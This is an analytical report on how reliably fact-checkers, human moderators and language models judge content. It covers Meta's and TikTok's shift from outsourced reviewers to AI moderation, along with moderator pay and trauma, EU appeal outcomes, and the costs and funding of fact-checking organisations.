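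*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in Donald Trump's statements as president. The *Post*'s and PolitiFact's ratings of how deceptive a statement was correlated at 0.45, where 1 is perfect. Yet of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true, only one appeared in the *Post*'s database of false and misleading claims. The database left out true statements, so this comparison cannot show that the *Post* thought the other 63 were true. American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* found still higher agreement, 95% to 100%, on campaign advertisements in 2008 and 2012, though the comparison involved only 150 claims.

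Ordinary social media posts seem to be harder. In *@Grok Is This True?*, which covers posts from 2025, professional fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time on a sample of 100 posts from X. Grok's replies agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. Both models were more than 40 percentage points below a perfect score, but only about 6 to 10 points below the rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

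A model could score above even 64%. If two of three fact-checkers call a claim false and the third calls it uncertain, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a model that answers "false" agrees with two of the three people.

Experts also disagree about accuracy. The specialists in Wilde and colleagues' study reached an agreement score (alpha) of 0.83 when they classified the type of source an answer cited, but only 0.39 when they judged whether its claims were true. Most of the difference came from how strictly they applied the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably disagree about how much evidence "most" requires. For *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts judged the same five claims using the same research abstracts. Their agreement remained low even after several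 rounds of changes to the task, although five claims are too few to support a general conclusion.

Fact-checking organisations rarely check the same claim. Altuncu and colleagues collected English-language fact-checks from 39 organisations and found that only 2,977 of 113,762 distinct claims (2.6%) had been checked by more than one. These were generally popular claims, so how often fact-checkers agree on them may not be typical of other claims.

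### How often moderators disagree

*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million decisions by volunteer moderators and bots in 24 Reddit communities. About one in seven decisions were part of a dispute in which one moderator approved a comment and another removed it. Moderators could disagree more often than this, since the records show a dispute only if a second moderator acts. But these communities were mostly political and had chosen to publish their records, so they may have had more disputes than most communities.

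Written rules help annotators agree, but they leave room for interpretation. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators reviewed Arabic posts that Facebook had removed. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's published standards and 0.37 when they used their own opinions. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, kappa for the main hate-speech labels was 0.50.

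The Bluesky study by Majumdar and colleagues shows how much such disagreements can affect a key. The two researchers who labelled its random sample at first agreed on 97% of the posts, but the 31 posts they disagreed on outnumbered the 27 that the final key marked as unsafe. Different decisions on a handful of those 31 could have noticeably changed every model's recall.

### When violations are rare

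Small error rates matter more when few posts break a rule. Suppose 1,000 of one million posts break a rule, and a detector has a recall of 95% and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable posts. It flags 950 violations and 9,990 acceptable posts, so only 8.7% of its 10,940 flags are correct, even though its accuracy across all posts is 99%.

The same detector looks much better on a test set that contains more violations:

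| Share of posts that break the rule | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |

A human reviewer with the same recall and false-alarm rate would also be right about only 8.7% of flagged posts.

The problem affects answer keys too. Suppose people label the million posts and find every violation but also wrongly mark 0.1% of the acceptable posts as violations. Their key would contain 1,000 real violations and 999 mistaken ones. A detector that judged every post correctly would appear to miss almost half the violations.

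*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily sample of content and estimate how often users see violations. Because false alarms distort the estimate more than misses do, staff write the model's instructions mainly to reduce them. Specialists who recheck the false alarms usually find borderline material, so the 9,990 mistaken flags in the example may not all be on obviously harmless posts.

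If the error rates are known, the true share of violations can be recovered:

True share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the detector flags 1.094% of posts, so the corrected share is (0.01094 − 0.01) ÷ (0.95 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1%. The correction doesn't show which flags are wrong.

Someone has to recheck the flags to find the wrong ones. Suppose a person reviews all 10,940 flags with the same error rates as the detector, but makes mistakes unrelated to the detector's. About 903 violations and 100 false alarms would still be flagged, so 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. Running the same model again would help much less, because it would probably repeat most of its mistakes.

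### Scattered and repeated errors

Reviewers who work separately make many of their mistakes on different posts, while a single model tends to repeat a mistake on every similar post. As a result, two methods with the same error rate can do different amounts of harm. Suppose 50,000 people write 20 acceptable posts each, and a platform suspends anyone who has three posts removed. Human reviewers wrongly remove 1% of the posts at random, which gets about 50 people suspended. A model also wrongly removes 1%, but it removes every post by 500 people who write about recovering from addiction, so all 500 are suspended.

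The human reviewers and the model each make 10,000 errors. With human reviewers, each person has about a 0.1% chance of losing three or more posts, so the platform wrongly suspends about 50 people. With the model, the platform wrongly suspends all 500.

Missing the same violations every time also helps people who want to break the rules. If reviewers miss 5% of violations at random, a spammer who posts 100 copies of an advertisement gets about five past them. If a model always misses the same 5%, a spammer who finds a version it misses can get all 100 copies through.

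Scattered errors are also easier to outvote. If three reviewers each make unrelated mistakes 5% of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. Pinterest uses the majority vote of three human reviews to test its model. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) found that the average ratings of small, politically balanced groups of laypeople matched professional fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the professionals' matched one another. Asking one model three times helps little if it gives the same wrong answer each time.

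Using several different models may help, because they can make different mistakes. One model tested for *Safety-Flag* (2026) flagged too many harmless posts, while another missed harmful ones. But models can also make the same mistake, as all six in the Zefr study did with the video about caffeine addiction. People can too, if they have the same training or background, or follow the same badly written rule.

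On the other hand, a repeated error is easier to find and fix. In the suspension example, an audit of 1,000 random posts would find about 10 mistakes whether the reviewers or the model made the decisions. The reviewers' mistakes would have little in common, but the model's would all concern recovery from addiction. Engineers could change the model's instructions and rerun the affected decisions, whereas no single change would correct the reviewers. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest uses confirmed errors to improve its model's instructions.

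This advantage depends on the audit including some of the affected posts. If the model's mistake affected only 100 of the million posts, a random audit of 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of missing them all. The platform might then learn of the problem only from appeals. An auditor also has to recognise the mistake, which is harder for someone who does not know the language or subject.

### Correct verdicts and defensible ones

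A verdict can be correct without being defensible. Suppose a model flags a video that does promote drugs, but only because the title contains the word "grass". An accuracy test would count the verdict as correct. But on appeal, the platform would need to show which rule the video broke and what in the video broke it. The Zefr study did not test whether the models could justify their verdicts, since they could answer only yes or no.

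A verdict can also be defensible at the time and later look wrong. On 9 April 2021, Snopes checked a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack, and rated it unproven. PolitiFact rated the claim false three days later. An answer key based on the later rating would count Snopes's verdict as an error, even if it was right given the evidence available on 9 April. Wilde and colleagues reduce this problem by telling labellers when each AI answer was written, so they can judge it by what was known then.

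People don't always record their reasons either. In the Reddit data, only 594,000 of 3.7 million comments (16%) had an interpretable reason for any moderation decision. Some fact-checkers told Warren and colleagues that their own verdicts were hard to explain, but they pointed to the evidence when pressed.

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a proposal to let models decide easy cases quickly and, in hard cases, write reasons that help human experts decide. Those reasons need their own test, because a model can write a fluent justification for a wrong verdict. Testers must check that any quoted evidence exists, that it supports the verdict and that the rule applies. If a model reached the right verdict on 95% of posts and gave sound reasons for 80% of those, the platform could use the model's reasons to defend 76% of its decisions.

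## Content moderation: paid reviewers and the models replacing them

Meta has long used outsourcing companies to hire many of the people who review posts on Facebook and Instagram. These companies recruit and train the reviewers and bill Meta for their time. One is the consulting firm Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

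### Wages and pace

Casey Newton's *The Trauma Floor* (2019), an investigation for The Verge, describes a site in Phoenix, Arizona, where the outsourcing firm Cognizant paid reviewers $15 an hour. One reviewer spent less than 30 seconds on each post and made up to 400 decisions a day. At 400 decisions in an eight-hour shift, that is 50 an hour, or 30 cents in wages per decision.

In *The Silent Partner Cleaning Up Facebook for $500 Million a Year* (2021), Adam Satariano and Mike Isaac of the *New York Times* reported that Accenture billed Facebook $50 or more an hour for each reviewer in the United States, some of whom started at $18 an hour. At 50 decisions an hour, Facebook would have paid about $1 per decision.

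Reviewers in poorer countries earn far less. Some Facebook moderators in Nairobi, working for the outsourcing firm Sama, took home as little as $1.50 an hour, according to Billy Perrigo's *Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop* (*Time*, 2022). At the Phoenix pace, they would have earned 3 cents a decision. If Sama marked up wages by the same proportion as Accenture, Facebook would have paid about 8 cents a decision.

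These differences affect how much automation saves. In the Bluesky study, Gemini 3.5 Flash cost about 1 cent a post, which would save 99 cents compared with an American reviewer but only 7 cents compared with a Kenyan one. If the model makes one more error per 100 posts than either reviewer, the American reviewer is cheaper than the model overall when an error costs more than $99, and the Kenyan reviewer is cheaper when an error costs more than $7.

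Turnover raises the cost of human review because the outsourcing company has to train a replacement for everyone who leaves. New reviewers in Phoenix trained for about three and a half weeks, which at $15 an hour comes to $2,100 in wages. A reviewer who then stays for a year, making 400 decisions a day for 240 days, makes 96,000 decisions, so training adds about 2 cents to the cost of each. If reviewers leave after three months, it adds about 9 cents.

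Human accuracy scores are also imprecise. Newton reports that auditors rechecked 50 or 60 of a reviewer's roughly 1,500 decisions each week, and that Facebook's target was 95%. With a sample that small, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time will score 91% or less about one week in seven by chance.

### The cost of injury

Moderators watch material that platforms want to keep from their users. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026), Lynda Ouazar, who worked for TikTok for three years, says this material included terrorism, rape, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of children.

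In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the material they reviewed had harmed their mental health. The settlement covered about 11,250 current and former moderators. Each would receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosed condition could claim up to $50,000 in damages. YouTube settled a similar case for $4.3 million in 2022. The *Guardian* reported in December 2024 that doctors in Kenya had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had moderated Facebook. The diagnoses were part of a lawsuit against Meta and Sama, so they do not show how common the disorder is among moderators generally.

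The price per decision does not include this harm. Facebook's settlement came to about $4,600 per moderator, or 5 cents a decision if each worked for a year at the Phoenix pace. That is small compared with the $1 a decision that Facebook paid in the United States, but more than the 3 cents a Kenyan moderator received in wages. Adding it to the Kenyan price in the example above would raise the break-even error cost from $7 to $12. A settlement is a poor measure of the harm, however, because it reflects what the two sides would accept to avoid a trial.

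The best reason to automate moderation is to prevent injury to reviewers. The financial savings come from paying people less or paying fewer of them, but a model that removes a video of a killing can also spare someone from watching it. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues count this protection among the likely benefits in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They co-chair the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

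How well automation protects moderators from harm depends on which posts the model handles. Suppose a moderator sees 400 posts a day, 20 of them (5%) graphic. If a model handles 80% of the queue, all of it harmless, a quarter of the remaining posts are graphic. Fewer moderators are needed, but one who still reviews 400 posts a day now sees 100 graphic ones, five times as many as before. Meta intends a better division of work, since it lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the tasks it will give to AI.

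### How the replacement has gone

TikTok began cutting its European moderation teams in the summer of 2025. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, counts 300 jobs cut in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany, then 300 in London on 22 August. On 1 July 2026 the company announced it would cut 667 jobs in Ireland, or 40% of its staff there. Most were in the department responsible for moderation and safety in Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. A trade union said in an open letter that the threatened jobs included those of language experts, specialists in child abuse and violent extremism, and people who write the rules.

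AI does not account for all of these cuts. Israel reports that the platforms are also moving some of the work to countries where labour is cheaper, which could save most of the wage bill even if the models don't improve.

TikTok defends its approach by pointing to how much it already automates. Elton reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them with automated technology. The remaining 3% could still be as many as 5.6 million videos, or about 62,000 a day. The percentage also counts only removals, so it excludes videos that moderators watch and correctly leave up, which take just as much work.

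Meta (March 2026) said in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies. It would deploy each system only after it had consistently performed better than existing methods. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

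By June the plan looked much faster. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that language models had already taken over half of the requests for human review, and that Meta wanted them to handle 90% for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the first half of the change to 2025, before the public announcement. Some later accounts described the target more broadly than it was reported, as 90% of all moderation, including *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) from the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of digital-rights groups.

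The *Financial Times* expected savings of billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason and pointed to better quality.

Meta was also cutting its own staff. A Reuters investigation in August 2026 described Project OT (Organisation Transformation), which Mark Zuckerberg and other executives planned in January. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, they considered shrinking some teams by as much as 60%, with AI agents doing much of the daily work and fewer people overseeing them. They planned two rounds of layoffs, in May and November. Zuckerberg called off the second on 19 May, hours before the first began. Meta then cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce, and moved 7,000 people into AI roles, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*.

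Project OT is weak evidence about moderation. Meta did not say which teams it considered cutting by 60%, though APC reports that the May layoffs included staff who worked on platform safety. The project does show how misleading a measure of output can be. According to internal figures that Reuters saw, code changes to Meta's internal systems rose by 220% in a year, while the number of new or improved features reaching users rose by 36%, or about 58% fewer features for each code change. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%. A count of posts removed can mislead in the same way if nobody checks how many should have been removed.

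### Meta's accuracy figures

Meta said in March that in early tests its systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation (posts that offer or ask for sex) as its review teams did, while reducing the rate of mistakes by more than 60%.

Finding "twice as much" could mean that the AI found 20% of such posts and the reviewers 10%, or that it found 90% and they found 45%. The AI may also have found more mainly because it read more posts, rather than because it judged them better. Reviewers see only the posts that users report or software sends them, whereas a model can read far more. Meta did not say whether the reviewers and the AI had judged the same posts.

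The drop in mistakes is just as hard to interpret, because Meta did not define the mistake rate or give the number of posts in the test. Suppose reviewers correctly removed 100 posts and wrongly removed 20. If the rate is the share of removals that were wrong, a 60% cut lowers it from 17% to 6.7%, and the AI would make about 14 wrong removals along with its 200 correct ones. If the rate is the share of all examined posts that were wrongly removed, and both sides examined the same number, the AI would make only 8 wrong removals. Either result would be an improvement.

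Meta also did not say who decided the correct answers for its test. It trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online. If similar decisions also served as the correct answers, the test measured agreement with reviewers, and no model could outscore them. For a model to do better than the reviewers, someone else must have judged the cases where the two disagreed, or at least rechecked them. It also matters whether those judges knew which decisions came from the AI.

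Meta's other March claims rely less on an answer key. Meta said that its systems reduced user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. That is a better sign of success because the reports come from people outside the company, though they can also fall because users stop reporting. A wider test reduced views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations by 7%. Meta also counted 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, but nobody can tell whether that is a large share without knowing the total number of attempts.

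By June, Meta had found more broadly that its language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average when enforcing the rules, and caught 10% more actual violations. If that is right, a model that costs less than a reviewer is cheaper overall, however much each error costs.

The improvement is still modest. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so about one in ten was a mistake. These figures cover software as well as people, but they are a plausible starting point. Suppose reviewers make 900 correct removals and 100 wrong ones. Finding 10% more violations would raise correct removals to 990, and making 13% fewer mistakes would reduce wrong ones to 87. Precision would rise from 90% to about 92%.

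Models can also make fewer mistakes than people on average but more on some types of content. If sexual solicitation accounted for a tenth of reviewers' mistakes and the models cut those by 60%, that alone would lower the total by 6%. Mistakes on everything else would have to fall by only about 8% to reach the 13% average reduction. If solicitation accounted for more than about 22% of mistakes, the models would be making more mistakes than people on the rest. This is only an illustration, because the two results may come from different tests. Figures for each type of content and each language would show whether the models do worse than people on any of them.

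In November, Meta was still citing the same two numbers and attributed them to its latest tests. It had been changing the model in the meantime. The *Financial Times* reported in June that Meta was telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark, and Meta has not said which model produced the numbers.

Meta plans to use AI to help measure how much violating content remains on its platforms, starting with its next reports. This may make its figures harder for outsiders to interpret. A model that measures violations may miss the same posts as the model that enforces the rules, and the reports would then understate how much violating content remains.

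### What employees say

In November 2026 Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the company's AI moderation systems often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that broke no rule. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes one employee who called the situation "really a mess" and had tried to contact certain teams only to find that they no longer existed. Another said that users with complicated cases now struggled to reach anyone who could help, even if they knew somebody at Meta.

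Accounts of the staffing cuts differ. Dupré reports that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that layoffs reduced some groups by half or two-thirds. A team of 30 would have 20 people if two-thirds remained, but 10 if two-thirds were cut.

Meta replied with its figures of 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violating posts removed, said that users could appeal, and called claims of politically biased enforcement baseless. Both sides could be right, because models that improve on both measures overall can still make more mistakes in, say, Turkish. Employees who handle complaints would also see the failures and few of the successes. But they see cases that Meta does not publish, and they have little to gain from criticising their employer.

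The same article cites Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a rise from about 18 a month to 110. The group can count only the cases it learns about, and it may be learning about more of them because it has become better known. The numbers are also tiny for platforms of this size, so they are more a reason to look for better data than a measure of the error rate.

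### Appeals in the European Union

Under the Digital Services Act, users in the EU can take a moderation dispute to an independent body, which decides whether the platform followed its own rules. The decision does not bind the platform. One such body is Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions it made between April 2025 and March 2026 on disputes involving platforms including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube.

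In 2,907 of these cases the Centre saw the disputed content, and it overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 (59%). In the other 7,378 the platform did not supply the content, and the Centre ruled for the user by default. Counting these default rulings as platform errors would give a meaningless reversal rate of 88%.

The results vary a good deal by subject:

| Rule | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned |
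|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 (60%) | 138 of 183 (75%) |
| Fraud and scams | 19 of 33 (58%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 111 of 229 (48%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Harassment and bullying | 17 of 40 (43%) | 29 of 79 (37%) |
| Misinformation | 0 of 12 (0%) | 96 of 310 (31%) |

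Platforms seem to remove too much content under their restricted-goods rules and too little under their hate-speech rules. A false post often breaks no rule, so the low rates for misinformation do not show that platforms are good at judging truth.

Like the figures from the platforms' internal appeals, these percentages are not error rates. Meta's figures imply that about 10% of Facebook's removals are wrong, while the Centre overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed. Both can be true if people whose posts Facebook wrongly removed are about 11 times as likely to bring a dispute as people whose posts it rightly removed. That is plausible, so the Centre's data neither confirm nor contradict Meta's figure.

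The overturn rate is even less certain because the Centre saw the post in only about a third of its nearly 1,800 removal cases. If it had seen the rest, the share overturned could have been anywhere from 17% to 84%.

Three organisations that monitor hate speech supplied more than 1,000 of the cases about content left up, so they probably account for most of the hate-speech row. They look for violations that platforms have missed, so a high reversal rate is likely, and their cases are mainly useful for finding out what those violations are. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed disputes, almost all of them about hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or never assessed. The Polish association Never Again won 64%. As far as Appeals Centre Europe knows, the platforms have acted on only a handful of the decisions in these organisations' cases.

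The data cannot yet show whether language models moderate better than people, because the period ends in the month Meta announced its new systems and the Centre does not separate decisions by people from decisions by software. But the figures give a baseline. If the models are better, platforms should lose fewer disputes over Slovak hate speech in 2027, provided digiQ keeps choosing cases the same way.

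### Where models do better and worse

The evidence for models is strongest on tasks that consist of reviewing many items. In the Zefr study, cheap models found nearly as many unsuitable videos as people did, and one found slightly more. In the Bluesky sample, Gemini caught more unsafe posts than the platform's existing mix of people and software, but it also raised more false alarms.

Models may also be better at combining weak clues. In one example from Meta, someone logged into an account from a new location, changed the password and edited the profile. Each change looked harmless to a reviewer, but the AI recognised the combination as a takeover. It also detected a fake sporting-goods shop from a real logo, very low prices and a suspicious web address. Both are single cases that Meta chose. Outside evidence on fraud is less encouraging. The Centre overturned 36 of 45 decisions to leave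 up suspected scams, although nobody outside the platforms knows which system made those decisions.

Models do worse when the meaning of a post depends on context. Aswad and colleagues say that AI systems still have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language. The Zefr models made similar mistakes, and Meta's employees describe the same problem.

People miss context too. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted only after she complained to employees she knew. After their first request for a special review, Meta removed a sexual insult but not the threats, which it identified on a second review. This all happened in 2025, before the new systems, so a model would have to do better than a process that failed badly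 in this case.

The comparison is similar for less common languages. Meta says that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier methods covered about 80 languages. It has not published the new systems' accuracy in any of these languages, and a system that can process a language may still fail to recognise slurs in it. But some languages had almost no human reviewers. When anti-Muslim posts spread in Sri Lanka before the violence of 2018, Facebook had only two people to review content in Sinhala, according to a consultancy that Meta hired. A mediocre model could improve on that, but it would be a poor replacement for a well-staffed team of Slovak or Polish speakers.

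Nobody outside Meta can judge how well it handles disabled accounts, one of the areas where it promised that people would keep a key role. The Oversight Board's request for public comments on account bans drew more than 750 that met its terms, many from users who believed that no person had reviewed their case, even on appeal. Users cannot see who made a decision, so these complaints do not prove that Meta broke its promise. The Appeals Centre could have checked some of the bans, but Meta supplied the content in only about 2% of eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts (fewer than 100 of more than 4,600).

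Aswad and colleagues have asked Meta to publish its test results. An independent test of the 13% claim would not cost much. If reviewers are wrong in 10% of removals and models in 8.7%, a random sample of about 7,900 removals by each would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $1 per check, this would cost about $16,000, or roughly $380,000 to repeat the test in all 24 official EU languages. Using three expert judges for each post would cost several times as much. So would measuring how many violations reviewers and models miss, because violations are rare. Even several million dollars would be less than 1% of the billions the change reportedly saves Meta each year.

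## What a fact-check costs and who still funds it

Facebook paid an outsourcing firm about $1 for each moderation decision in the United States and American fact-checkers about $800 for each article. The company, now called Meta, still buys fact-checks in other countries. Some of these suppliers publish their accounts, so readers can compare the price of a fact-check with the cost of producing it.

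### What Meta pays

Facebook's contracts bind fact-checkers to secrecy, but several described their terms anonymously in the spring of 2019 for the BBC's *Matter of fact-checkers*. The company paid a fixed fee for each article explaining a verdict, about $800 in the United States and $200 in poorer countries. From the beginning of 2019 it also limited how many articles it would pay for, typically to 40 a month for each organisation. An organisation that published 40 paid articles every month would earn about $384,000 a year in the United States, or $96,000 in a poorer country.

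Facebook told the BBC that fact-checkers rarely exceeded the limit. One editor said staff held articles back until the next month when they got close to it, to avoid working unpaid. In one Latin American country, Facebook's queue for fact-checkers held 491 items. One organisation working at the limit would have needed about a year to clear them, at a cost of $98,200.

Other disclosures roughly fit the $800 fee. Facebook paid FactCheck.org about $229,600 in 2019 and Lead Stories $359,000, according to Popular Information's *The facts about Facebook's fact-checking program*, which would cover 287 and 449 articles at $800 each. News in Asia's *Faster facts* reports that the French newspaper *Libération* received $245,000 for 290 fact-checks in 2018, or $845 each. Full Fact received much more per fact-check, with $171,800 for 96 in six months of 2019, or $1,790 each. Facebook paid more in busy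 periods such as elections, which may explain part of the difference.

Newer figures are scarce. Meta paid Full Fact £342,712 in 2025, according to Full Fact's *Funding* page, and its *Annual Review 2025* (2026) lists 643 fact-checks that year. If all of them qualified for payment, Meta paid an average of £533 each, or about $700 at $1.30 to the pound, and more if only some did. So the price does not seem to have fallen sharply since 2019, at least in Britain.

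### What a fact-check costs to produce

The time a fact-check takes gives one estimate of its cost, which can be higher or lower than the fee. FactCheck.org had two people working full-time on Facebook content, so 287 articles a year would be about 144 each, or one every 1.6 working days. Full Fact spent £2,455,450 on an average of 43 employees in 2024, according to its *Report of the Trustees and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2024). That is about £57,100 a person, or £250 a working day. At that rate, 1.6 days of work costs about £400, or $520. An $800 fee would leave $280 for editing, rent and other costs.

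Dividing an organisation's whole budget by its output gives a much higher figure. Full Fact spent £2,831,626 in 2024 and published just over 1,000 fact-checks, which works out at about £2,830 ($3,700) each. But that budget also paid for fundraising, campaigns to change the law and AI tools that 45 organisations used. Leaving out fundraising (£262,913) and the technology projects that Google funded (about £521,000) brings the figure down to about £2,050 ($2,700). That is still too high, because it includes the campaigning.

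| Basis | Cost per fact-check |
|---|---|
| Facebook's fee in poorer countries, 2019 | $200 |
| 1.6 days of staff time at Full Fact's average pay, 2024 | $520 |
| Facebook's fee in the United States, 2019 | $800 |
| Facebook's payments to Full Fact, 2019 | $1,790 |
| Full Fact's budget without fundraising and Google-funded technology, 2024 | $2,700 |
| Full Fact's whole budget, 2024 | $3,700 |

The budget method is also unstable. Full Fact's income in 2025 was £3,054,478. If it spent all of that, each of its 643 fact-checks cost £4,750, 68% more than the year before. This increase doesn't mean the work became 68% harder, because Full Fact also published 196 explainers and blog posts in 2025 and may have counted some similar articles as fact-checks in 2024.

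A buyer in a rich country should expect to pay $500 to $800 to have one more claim checked, because the organisation that does the checking already exists. That price doesn't cover all of the organisation's work, so anyone deciding whether to keep it open has to consider its whole budget.

### How much money is left

In its survey for 2025, the International Fact-Checking Network heard from 141 organisations in 71 countries, or 77.5% of its members. Of these, 67.2% described themselves as financially vulnerable, for example because they relied on one funder or on short grants. Another 8.8% were in crisis, which could mean that they had trouble paying staff or might close within six months. Among all respondents, 38.3% cut staff, up from 14.9% in 2024, and 23.4% added staff. These results probably understate the damage because they leave out organisations that had already closed.

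Nearly three-quarters of these organisations had a budget below $500,000, and 14.2% had less than $20,000, which would pay for 25 articles at Facebook's American fee or 100 at its fee for poorer countries. 56.9% got at least half of their income from one source.

The survey reports that Meta's average share of fact-checkers' income fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, but the two figures may not be comparable. *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) describes the 2024 figure as the average among organisations in Meta's programme, while the network describes the 2025 figure as the average across all respondents. About 61% of respondents were in the programme in 2024, so the average across all respondents would have been about 28% that year, and Meta's share would not have fallen. The drop in programme participation, from about 61% to 56.2%, is better evidence of a decline. TikTok's average share of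 income also fell, from 11.9% to 5.1%.

Closures have been less common than the financial results suggest. In *2026 census*, an annual count for the Reporters' Lab at Duke University, Ryan (2026) found 437 active fact-checking projects on 1 June 2026, about 6% below the 2024 peak of 464. In 2025, 10 projects opened and more than 30 closed, compared with 13 openings and 13 closures in 2024. The count gives a new local project the same weight as the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker, which the newspaper abandoned after almost 20 years, but a count of articles shows a similar decline. Fact-checkers tagged about 38,000 articles for search engines in the first five months of 2025, about 6% fewer than in the same period of 2024.

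At that pace they would publish about 91,000 tagged articles a year. Buying all of them at Facebook's 2019 fees would cost between $18 million and $73 million, depending on how many came from rich countries. Meta reportedly expects to save billions of dollars a year by automating moderation, so a small part of those savings could pay for every tagged fact-check in the world.

### What politics, business and AI each caused

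In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Meta announced that it would replace its American fact-checking programme with Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) calls the decision a sop to the Trump administration. Mantzarlis used to direct the International Fact-Checking Network and is hardly neutral, but the programme's low cost supports a political explanation. Popular Information estimated that Facebook spent about $2 million on American fact-checks in 2019, or 0.003% of its revenue. Even if the programme had grown fiftyfold, it would have cost only 0.14% of Facebook's 2019 revenue. Politics had also influenced how the programme began. A former employee said that Facebook considered checking facts itself after the 2016 election, but hired outsiders because it feared charges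 of bias.

In September 2026 Meta announced a test of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, and the Oversight Board urged it to keep professional fact-checking as well, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Fourteen organisations in the region take part in Meta's fact-checking programme, according to Reta's *Checagem profissional de conteúdo nas redes vive crise na América Latina* (2026). At the 2019 fee and limit, Meta would pay them a total of about $1.3 million a year. Meta left Brazil out of the test. Ivan Paganotti, a journalism researcher at the University of São Paulo, says Meta may treat Brazil differently partly because it regulates platforms more strictly.

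The closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, also reduced media funding in Eastern Europe, Asia, Africa and Latin America. Mark Frankel, Full Fact's head of public affairs, said charitable foundations became nervous after Trump returned to office but had begun to give more freely by mid-2026.

*Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (Tobitt, 2026) describes the largest recent loss of corporate funding at a single fact-checker. Google provided more than £1 million of Full Fact's £2.9 million income in 2024, directly or through funds it supported, and then cut the grants or let them lapse. It may have had political as well as commercial reasons. Full Fact eliminated 11 posts at the end of 2025, about a quarter of its staff, and Frankel told Tobitt it was probably producing fewer fact-checks than a year earlier. Full Fact cut the jobs because it lost Google's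 funding, and no model took over the work.

Other closures have similar causes. Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. The *Washington Post* did not replace its fact-checker, Glenn Kessler, after he took a buyout. Ryan names only a few of the projects that closed, so AI may have played a part in some of the others.

The main claim that AI has cost fact-checkers money comes from Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network. She told the movement's annual conference that AI-generated summaries and monopolistic platforms had undercut its business models (Jacobson, 2026, *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*). A reader who gets an answer from a search engine's summary may never visit the fact-checker's site, see its advertisements or donate. Readership of Full Fact's website fell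 from 4.7 million people in 2024 to just under 4 million in 2025, though 2024 was an election year in Britain and Full Fact published less in 2025.

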